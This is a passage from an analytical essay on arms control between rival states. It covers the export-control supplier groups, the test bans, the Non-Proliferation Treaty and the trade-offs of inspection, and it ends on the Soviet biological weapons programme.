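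COCOM lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's seventeen members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and agreed to keep applying their restrictions in the meantime. The new body kept the practice of licensing sensitive exports from a common list but dropped the norm against selling to Moscow.

In a collection published by China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network on China, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Rogier Creemers trace how China went from being a target of COCOM's Cold War controls to building its own. They find that China now uses its system mainly to deter and coerce in economic conflicts, in response to what Beijing sees as the American use of trade as a weapon. China has used controls on critical minerals against both the United States and Japan. In this respect, an outsider copied export controls without accepting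 the purpose that the supplier groups attach to them.

The Australia Group also excludes both Russia and China, but its controls target chemical and biological weapons rather than a named bloc. Its 42 member countries and the European Union publish their control lists for anyone to use. The Australia Group (2026) reports that many non-members apply them. In 2025 Albania and Montenegro formally declared that they would follow the group's rules, the first states to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. These are small states, and Albania and Montenegro hope to join the European Union, whose law already includes the lists. Their declarations are better evidence that a standard can spread among willing states than that it can influence a rival.

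China applied to the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 2000s. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that all three applications stalled because members still had concerns about Chinese exports, and that China then lost interest. Members thus used admission as a test of conduct, in line with the theory of late entry, but China stopped trying to pass it. SIPRI now suggests reviewing the old applications, in the hope that membership would bring China's controls closer to the common lists. Members may be hard to persuade because of how Russia has used its seat in the missile regime, which admitted it in 1995, less than a decade after the regime's founding.

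Non-members have widely followed the supplier groups' control lists, which SIPRI describes as the main reference for many of them as well as for members. This is partly because UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliged every state to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction, and copying an existing list can save a government years of technical work. A state can therefore adopt a list on paper without much commitment to the norm, and its adoption shows little about how carefully it examines a profitable sale.

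### Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded COCOM with looser rules. Its members keep common lists and exchange information about sales, but each decides for itself what to license. If one member refuses a sale, another may approve it, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, whereas COCOM had a rule against such undercutting. The looser terms allowed Russia to join as one of the 33 founders in 1996. The group has since grown to 42 members, including India.

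Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed a series of additions to the lists. It has also obstructed the admission of new members for some time, even when candidates meet all the conditions, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The other members cannot expel Russia without its consent. An analysis quoted by WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls, concludes that Russia values its seat for the status it brings and for the power to stop proposals that might harm it.

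The group still makes some changes to its control lists. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members updated entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, and removed some underwater lighting and temperature sensors that no longer had military importance. The European Union's list of November 2026 gives a rough idea of the pattern. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update*, the changes from the international groups mostly relaxed or clarified existing controls. The two tighter controls it highlights, on machines that make DNA and on a chemical used in weapons, came from the Australia Group.

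Other members have responded by acting together outside the arrangement. Since 2024, according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others have introduced largely matching but legally separate controls on quantum technology. The European Union's common list could include only items that its members had committed internationally to control. So in May 2025 the member states confirmed such commitments for items that Russia had blocked, and the Union listed them later that year. In April 2026 they accepted a second set of commitments, mainly for advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

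Although blocked, the Wassenaar Arrangement still contributed to these controls. SIPRI notes that experts had discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing there before governments adopted the controls nationally. Even when a veto prevents a decision, the technical work can continue, and members that want to go ahead can use the resulting draft.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group overcame an earlier deadlock, which had lasted for years, over stricter rules for enrichment and reprocessing technology. In July 2009 the G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia, announced that its members would apply the draft rules nationally until the full group adopted them. The full group agreed on stronger guidelines in 2011. The states that had held out were mostly buyers and emerging suppliers, such as Turkey, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa, and they had specific objections that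 a redraft could meet. A redraft seems unlikely to satisfy Russia now, while the other members are trying to keep the controlled technology from its army.

Parallel controls are also harder for non-members to follow. A non-member that copies the Wassenaar lists will miss the additional items unless it also follows several national lists. Russia is one difficulty, and US policy is another. According to SIPRI, the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025, and Washington has used its controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. If the largest supplier is willing to trade a control away, other governments have less reason to accept losses for it.

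### How the groups do on the five tests

COCOM probably required the most of its members, who gave up sales to a whole bloc for decades, but they were also military allies of the United States with strong reasons of their own to keep weapons technology from the Soviet army. Costly restraint in the Nuclear Suppliers Group is easier to trace to a rule. From 1992 to 2008, most suppliers refused nuclear sales to India unless an old contract or a safety argument allowed them. When the Indian market became attractive enough, they changed the rule. France's cancellation of its reprocessing plant for Pakistan in 1977 was also expensive, but France acted more because of American pressure than because of the guidelines, which did not cover existing contracts.

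The groups differed more clearly in how they responded to breaches. COCOM's leading member punished the companies responsible, whereas Russia and China have faced no visible penalty for their sales to India and Pakistan. Both defended those sales in terms that the guidelines recognise, which suggests that they saw some value in appearing to comply. The other members only complained. An informal group cannot punish a nuclear power that also holds a veto, and excluding the rival would not have given the group a way to do so.

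The Nuclear Suppliers Group does best at attracting outsiders and surviving shifts in power. It grew from seven members to 48, and its central norm survived the end of the Soviet Union and the rise of China. It has also continued to amend its lists since 2022. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), delivered on behalf of the group's chair, reports changes after each annual meeting from 2023 to 2025, although SIPRI says that Russia has blocked additions there too. The Australia Group has also lasted through these events without Russia or China as members, but COCOM did not outlast the Cold War rivalry that produced it.

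An institution's survival is a poor guide to whether its norms last. The nuclear guidelines kept much of their influence through thirteen years without a full meeting. The Wassenaar Arrangement meets every year but cannot add the technologies of greatest concern to most of its members to its control lists.

The identity of the dangerous buyer explains this pattern better than membership alone, because Russia sits in both groups. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from third countries, so each gained when the other refused a sale. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia now blocks controls on items that its own army and industry might want to buy. A supplier group can include a rival when the members fear the same buyers, but it works badly once the rival is the buyer they fear. A group without the rival can then at least agree on a list of items to control.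 This explanation is based on only a handful of groups, and the Indian exception shows that members can put other interests ahead of even a shared fear of proliferation.

### The charge of a cartel

Buyer states have complained about supplier groups from the beginning. Developing countries saw the London meetings as a conspiracy by rich states to keep a valuable technology for themselves. When Britain wanted to control centrifuge parts in 1981, it went to the Zangger Committee instead of the London group, partly because the committee's authority came from a treaty, which made it less open to the charge of dividing states into nuclear "haves and have-nots". Later objections were more specific. Turkey argued in 2009 that new limits on enrichment technology would shut out the whole Middle East, even if the criteria were neutral. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa argued that subjective tests,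 such as a sale's effect on regional stability, would violate the treaty's promise of access to peaceful technology without discrimination.

Suppliers reply that they refuse very little. According to NTI, few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have been denied listed goods, and almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Tropepi adds that predictable rules give governments and companies the confidence to trade. Suppliers can also point out that in 1995 the parties to the treaty, most of them buyers, endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of new supply.

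The low number of refusals is reasonable evidence against the charge that suppliers obstruct ordinary nuclear power. It is weaker evidence on enrichment and reprocessing, where a government that expects a refusal may never apply. It also does not address who writes the rules. In November 1975 the founders discussed inviting "customer" countries, with India and Pakistan in mind, but decided nothing. Russia raised the idea again in 1991. The group later admitted several developing countries that both buy and sell, and these have used the consensus rule much as France did. Brazil and Argentina would not agree to make a more intrusive form of IAEA inspection a condition for buying enrichment technology, and by 2010 the draft rules accepted their membership of a joint inspection agency instead.

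## Unequal status: the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which gave the Zangger Committee its authority, also created the legal division between nuclear "haves and have-nots". It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. The 1963 test ban bound all its parties equally, but it too was less of a burden on the states that wrote it than on others. By the end of 1962 the United States had exploded about 300 nuclear devices and the Soviet Union more than 200, while France had exploded six and China none.

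Two rivals can agree on such a rule fairly easily, because neither gains an advantage over the other and most of the burden falls on states that have not yet built the weapon. Each rival then presses its own allies to accept. An ally that relies on a superpower for its defence or reactor fuel cannot easily refuse, and it cannot turn to the other superpower if that government also wants it to accept. The arrangement breaks down if only one rival takes part, because a superpower that denied the bomb to an ally while its opponent offered help might lose the ally without preventing it from building the weapon.

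The states that bear most of the burden have the least say in the rule, which invites the complaints about unfair procedure that Zimmermann and colleagues describe.

### The test ban of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. The moratorium collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), an American study of cooperation between the superpowers, lists what went wrong: doubts about verification, pressure at home to resume testing, and each side's wish to look better than the other to the public.

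Verification was difficult mainly for underground tests. Explosions in the air, in space or under water leave traces that other countries can detect from a distance, but the seismometers of the time could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States and Britain therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union regarded inspections as a cover for spying. By early 1963 the Soviet Union had offered two or three visits a year and the United States had reduced its demand to seven, but neither would go further. In July the three governments agreed to leave underground tests out of the ban, and they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

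The superpowers had settled on a rule that each could check without admitting inspectors, but it left out much of what mattered by allowing underground tests. Both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the treaty was shallow for them, though they gave up very large explosions, which were possible only in the open air.

Parties also promised not to encourage or take part in a forbidden test anywhere else, so the United States could no longer help an ally to test in the atmosphere. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each kept a veto over amendments. In 1991 a conference of the parties considered extending the ban to underground tests, but American opposition was enough to prevent it.

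More than a hundred other states later signed. West Germany hesitated because signing alongside East Germany might look like recognizing it, but signed after American assurances. France refused because its president, Charles de Gaulle, wanted an independent nuclear force that still needed testing, and he turned down the technical help that the United States hinted at. China was about a year away from its first test, and its government called the treaty a fraud that would preserve the existing nuclear monopoly.

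### Why France and China left the open air

| State | First test | Last open-air test | Last confirmed test | 1963 test ban | NPT | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1962 | 1992 | Author | Founder | Signed only |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 1949 | 1962 | 1990 | Author | Founder | Ratified 2000, withdrew ratification 2023 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 1958 | 1991 | Author | Founder | Ratified 1998 |
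| France | 1960 | 1974 | 1996 | Never signed | Joined 1992 | Ratified 1998 |
| China | 1964 | 1980 | 1996 | Never signed | Joined 1992 | Signed only |

France tested underground in Algeria from 1961 but returned to atmospheric tests when it moved them to the Pacific in 1966. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in May 1973. In an interim order, the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and tested again that summer, while New Zealand sent a frigate to the test area in protest. In 1974 the French government announced that the current series would be its last in the atmosphere. It exploded the last device on 14 September, and in December the court held that France was bound by its public statements and that nothing remained to decide.

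France had just ignored a court order, so it was probably not giving in to the court, even though the timing fits the lawsuit. It also had less need for open-air tests than before, because it had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968 and could now explode smaller devices in shafts beneath the atolls. Shafts take time and money, though, and France would have had little reason to build them if open-air tests had met no political opposition. The 1963 treaty had helped to create that opposition. Once the superpowers had stopped testing in the open air, France's neighbours could appeal to a standard that most governments had accepted. The norm probably influenced France through protest and litigation, so it makes little sense to treat them as alternatives to it.

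This reading fits China less well. Nobody took China to court, and it kept testing in the atmosphere for six years after France had stopped. By its last atmospheric test, in October 1980, it had tested the large warhead for its intercontinental missile, and it had been able to test underground since 1969. It was also seeking better relations with the West and Japan. Beijing did not promise to give up atmospheric testing until March 1986, so the commitment followed the change in conduct, as it did for many of the governments in von Stein's monetary data. China probably stopped mainly because it no longer needed atmospheric tests.

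No state has openly tested in the atmosphere since. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested underground, although North Korea never signed the 1963 treaty. Its foreign minister spoke in 2017 of exploding a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, but no such test followed. The most serious suspicion of a breach arose from a flash that an American satellite recorded over the South Atlantic in September 1979. Many analysts suspect an Israeli test, but an official American panel doubted that the flash was a nuclear explosion, and the United States never accused anyone.

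### How the superpowers drafted two classes

According to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian account, superpower cooperation on the treaty grew out of policies that the United States and the Soviet Union had followed separately since the start of the nuclear age. Each had refused to give nuclear weapons to states without them. By about 1960 both were departing from this policy. The Soviet Union had promised to help China acquire the bomb, though the two countries fell out before it transferred anything tangible. The United States was considering a NATO "multilateral force", in which allied crews would serve together on ships armed with nuclear missiles.

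Moscow objected to the multilateral force mainly because it might bring West Germany closer to the bomb. CNA reports that President Lyndon Johnson wanted a non-proliferation treaty and that Washington and Moscow worked out a deal on NATO between 1964 and 1966. Washington gave up the force and kept its bases. Under the treaty's first two articles, which record the deal, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer the weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and the other parties may not receive them. The articles do not mention American bombs that stay on allied soil in American custody.

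Russia later accused NATO of breaking the treaty by keeping those bombs in Europe. Alberque (2017), who reviewed the negotiating record, concludes that the two superpowers had worded the text together so that the arrangement would comply. In 2023 Moscow announced that it would station its own nuclear weapons in Belarus and defended the decision by pointing to American practice. This is what Deitelhoff and Zimmermann call a dispute over application, since both governments claimed to be following the rule.

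In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified under this definition because it had first tested in 1964, but a country that tested later, such as India, could join only by giving up its weapons. Only non-nuclear-weapon states have to accept IAEA safeguards.

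In return, the treaty recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Argentina still called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", as Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* recalls. Historians disagree about how much of a bargain it was. In a roundtable on the treaty's origins by Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), *Forum, No. 8*, Gheorghe cites research showing that the promise of peaceful assistance mostly continued existing US practice, and Gavin doubts that either superpower took its promises very seriously. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the negotiations, however, finds that superpower cooperation was necessary but not sufficient. The treaty needed wide consent to be legitimate, which let states without nuclear weapons write some of their preferences into it. They also obtained a limit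 of 25 years on the treaty's first term and the option of a review conference every five years.

### Holdouts and one withdrawal

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. India objected to the treaty's division of states into those allowed nuclear weapons and those forbidden them. Pakistan would not accept a restriction that India had refused, and Israel neither confirms nor denies having the bomb. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, was also still outside the treaty in 2025, but it has no nuclear programme.

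France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades. Gheorghe's review quotes a September 1975 conversation in which a Chinese vice-premier said Kissinger thought treaties were pieces of paper that anyone could tear up. France and China joined in 1992 as recognised nuclear powers, so they did not have to give up any weapons. The change was much greater for South Africa, which dismantled six bombs and joined in 1991, and for Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which agreed to send Soviet warheads to Russia and joined as states without nuclear weapons. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

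North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. CSIS, a Washington research institute, points out in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that it was the only state to leave in the treaty's first fifty years. CSIS adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea is close to being an exception, because it had begun separating plutonium while it was still a party.

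### The case for collusion

The NPT is commonly explained either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else or as a grand bargain that most states wanted. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that each explanation is incomplete without the other. In their model, most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will forgo the bomb if they expect others to do the same. A few want it regardless. If those few succeed, the willing states have less reason to hold back, so somebody has to coerce the few. The superpowers can manage this only if most states comply without pressure.

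The superpowers also have to act together. Coercing a state is a heavy burden, and a superpower that acted alone would bear all of it while its rival exploited the quarrel. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation collusion because Washington and Moscow reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and worked against the interests of particular states. It came late, in their view, because until well into the 1960s each superpower saw advantages in letting certain clients have the bomb. Both changed their minds after seeing France become a more difficult ally once it had nuclear weapons, and China quarrel openly with Moscow.

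Their evidence comes from the negotiating record and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. The two governments pressed reluctant states to join, responded to suspicious nuclear activity and avoided helping or reassuring states that wanted the bomb. A well-known episode fits the argument. In 1977, Soviet intelligence spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviet government told the United States, and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon the site.

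Historians have questioned the explanation more than the facts. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but thinks that trouble with allies was a minor cause. He argues that once the Soviet Union could strike American territory, both sides needed to stabilise Europe, and that keeping the bomb from West Germany was central to this. He cites a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might help to balance China.

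The United States made similar exceptions. It needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Hal Brands, another reviewer in the forum, quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, as saying that Washington would set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme "for the time being". These cases narrow Coe and Vaynman's argument but don't refute it. The superpowers worked together against proliferation when it threatened both of them, but less reliably when one of them saw a use for the state concerned.

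*A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely, raises a different objection. It argues that superpower rivalry had let holdouts escape pressure, and that the United States could entrench an unpopular treaty only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The rush of new members in the early 1990s supports this, although the end of apartheid and of military rule in Argentina and Brazil also removed some of the reasons for wanting the bomb. The two accounts may apply to different periods. Rivals wrote the rules and secured most of the early members, and a single dominant power then made the rules permanent. If so, the NPT is only partly a case of a norm made with a rival.

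### Did the treaty reduce proliferation?

NPT members seek nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but many members may never have wanted them. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted thirteen earlier statistical studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

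Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to improve on these studies in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, as a guide to its underlying preferences, and then matched members with similar non-members. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. They also found that members were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

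Matching works only if it captures how much each government wanted the bomb, and governments that want it have good reason to hide that. CSIS illustrates the problem with three imaginary members. The first never wanted nuclear weapons. The second did, but gave them up under pressure or in exchange for technology. The third joined under one government, and the next could not leave without revealing its plans. The treaty restrained only the second and third, but all three look alike in the data. There are also few cases of proliferation, and secrecy makes it hard to date the start and end of a programme, so recoding a handful of cases can change the results.

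Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their measure of preferences is imperfect, but their tests showed that a hidden factor would have to be very strong to reverse their finding. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that any method can fully separate the treaty's effect from the reasons for joining.

Even a perfect measure of preferences would not show what membership does. If superpowers put the most pressure on the states they can influence, and those states then join, the treaty's estimated effect includes some of the effect of that pressure. The two effects may also be hard to separate in practice. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that neither the treaty nor the IAEA has the power to enforce the rules, and that their contribution is to reveal what states are doing. Others have to act on that information. Kaplow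 (2015) finds that a state's pattern of memberships in nuclear agreements affects the likelihood that others will take on the burden of enforcement if it seeks the bomb, because they can infer something about its preferences from its memberships. The treaty may therefore change behaviour partly by sorting states, which blurs von Stein's distinction between constraining and screening.

### The 2026 review conference

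The NPT review conference held in New York in April and May 2026 ended without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Each time, a very small number of states blocked a text that most others would have accepted. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States blocked consensus in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and that Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In 2026 the United States insisted on language that faulted Iran, while Iran rejected it and complained that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants.

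Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already cut from the final draft any expression of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, which had expired in February. Elbahtimy, in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, nevertheless thinks the parties came remarkably close to agreement.

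Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes from the three failures that these conferences should not focus on regional issues. Avoiding them might have produced a document in 2026, but it would not have settled the non-nuclear states' complaint about their unequal status. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war with Iran and the recognised nuclear powers' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that governments still voice strong support for the treaty but do little to follow through. No state at the conference needed to argue that proliferation was acceptable. Iran, whose programme caused the deadlock, was negotiating as a party to the treaty.

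### The ban on all nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 extended the 1963 rule to underground explosions. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, which gives each of them a veto. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Even so, the five recognised nuclear powers stopped testing, and North Korea is the only state known to have exploded a nuclear device since 1998.

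Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban in November 2023. Its government said it wanted to be on the same footing as the United States and would not test unless Washington did. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then told Russian officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for testing.

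In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a small, concealed nuclear explosion in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the test ban treaty's monitoring stations said they had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test. Very small explosions are hard to detect, so the stations' data cannot settle whether one took place. Geo News reports that the last draft at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in May still described renewed testing by Russia, China and the United States as a risk.

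Both rivals have justified their statements about testing by what the other has done or might do, so each still treats a test as something that needs an excuse. But these excuses also make a rapid collapse of the norm more likely, because one confirmed explosion would let every other nuclear power use the justification it has already prepared. The 1958 moratorium ended in much the same way, with the United States resuming tests within two weeks of the Soviet Union.

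### Results on the five tests

South Africa and the three former Soviet republics are the best evidence that states will make sacrifices to comply, because they gave up weapons they already had on their territory. The recognised nuclear powers have done less. The world's nine nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about nine-tenths of them American or Russian. That is far below the Cold War peak, but the superpowers made most of the cuts when their rivalry eased, and the cuts are hard to trace to the NPT's promise of disarmament.

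Penalties for seeking nuclear weapons have varied with political circumstances. North Korea and Iran have faced heavy sanctions, and Iran has also been attacked. India lost most of its nuclear suppliers, then regained them through the 2008 exemption, while Israel has faced very little punishment. The ban on atmospheric tests has had no openly acknowledged breach since 1980, so other states have had few occasions to punish one.

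The 1963 test ban has had the most success with states outside it. France and China rejected the treaty but later followed its central rule against testing in the atmosphere, though China probably did so mainly for its own reasons. North Korea has followed the rule too. Nearly all the early critics of the NPT eventually joined it, but India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built weapons. The NPT has never included a status for them that they would accept.

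Both norms survived the end of the Soviet Union, though they depended on formal institutions to different degrees. The 1963 treaty has no secretariat, inspectors or regular meetings. The NPT relies on IAEA inspectors, who keep working when a review conference fails, and on powerful states to act on what the inspectors find. Whether those states will act is now in doubt. The Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy research group, warned in a January 2026 brief that the new arms race among the United States, Russia and China is encouraging other states to seek the bomb while weakening the means of stopping them. Macdonald had already asked whether China would want to enforce the rules with Washington as the Soviet Union did. China has accepted the privileges of a recognised nuclear power, but its reactor sales to Pakistan suggest that it will make exceptions for friendly states, as the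 superpowers did.

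## Inspecting a rival: biological and chemical weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to admit inspectors, so neither superpower had to show its arsenal to the other. The bans on biological and chemical weapons were more demanding for the superpowers, because they covered weapons that both had built. The Soviet Union helped negotiate both bans, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate. Comparing the two is about the closest history offers to a test of what inspection adds when the rival is a member.

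### Why rivals resist inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the failure of arms control between rivals mainly to the risk that an inspection will show a rival what to attack. They argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, cannot be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let its rival inspect it.

In their model, one state can build a weapon in secret while another watches for signs of it. Leaving out the small discount on future gains, the first state will keep its promise if

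[p + (1 − p)d] × L ≥ pG − c

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, G is the gain from having the weapon, c is the cost of trying, and L is the reward for compliance that the state loses once the other side finds out. In the model, the other side always detects a finished weapon, so p also appears on the left. With invented values of 0.2 for p, 40 for G, 2 for c and 12 for L, the other side needs at least a 38 per cent chance of detecting an unfinished effort to deter the state from trying. If better technology raises p to 0.3, the required chance rises to about 76 per cent.

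Let m be this minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, M, above which the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. When spies and satellites cannot supply m on their own, a deal is possible only if

m ≤ M

A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough openness to deter cheating. If inspectors learned only whether the other side was cheating, some level of monitoring would support a deal however great the temptation to cheat.

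Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty was confident it would notice any large excess, though Japan's cruiser violations suggest this confidence was less justified for smaller ships. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown France how weak British forces were.

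The trade-off probably did the most damage in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, yet he kept obstructing UN inspectors. Most of the sites he closed to them were his palaces and the offices of the security service that hid the weapons programmes and guarded his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. US officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that is hiding weapons can give the same reasons for refusing inspections, so a rival cannot easily tell whether the refusal is meant to hide weapons or protect the regime.

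Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that expose fewer secrets, as they did in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power. Later missile treaties, including New START, also limited inspectors to specific military sites.

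Coe and Vaynman suggest another remedy, a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides have to trust it, and the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq is a good reason they might not.

### Weapons that look like civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and on how widely armed forces and industry use it. Inspectors have to get closer when the uses look alike, and they see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases.

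| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, and space weapons since 1970: no agreements |

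They expect military uses of AI to join the cyber weapons and drones.

The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, while American officials feared that Soviet satellites concealed weapons. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information inspectors gathered could create "an unacceptable risk".

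Missiles became easier to limit between the 1960s and the early 1970s. A proposed freeze failed in the 1960s, when the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known open pads. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the SALT agreement that followed. Vaynman and Volpe instead cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed the visible differences between the two kinds of rocket. Better satellites and more distinct rockets both made cheating easier to spot, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the agreement.

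The ratings do less to explain biological and chemical weapons. Vaynman and Volpe give the modern versions of both the same scores: hard to recognise, little used by armed forces, and close to processes found throughout civilian industry. Yet they class chemical weapons as a technology that states can inspect and biological weapons as one that they cannot. Quantity may plausibly explain the difference. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and therefore large plants and depots, but it can keep a small sample of a pathogen and grow more within weeks. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a secret biological effort has a better chance of quick success and a smaller chance of detection than a chemical one.

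### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty on these weapons alone, although negotiators had until then dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto.

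The United States gave up little by making the promise, since it had already decided to destroy its stocks. At about the time of Nixon's announcement, however, the Soviet Union decided to build a large programme based on new genetic techniques, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

The Soviet Union breached the convention for nearly two decades. In 1973, a year after signing it, the government set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to run much of the weapons work. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Biological Weapons* gives the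 programme's peak staff as between 25,000 and 32,000, though other estimates are much higher.

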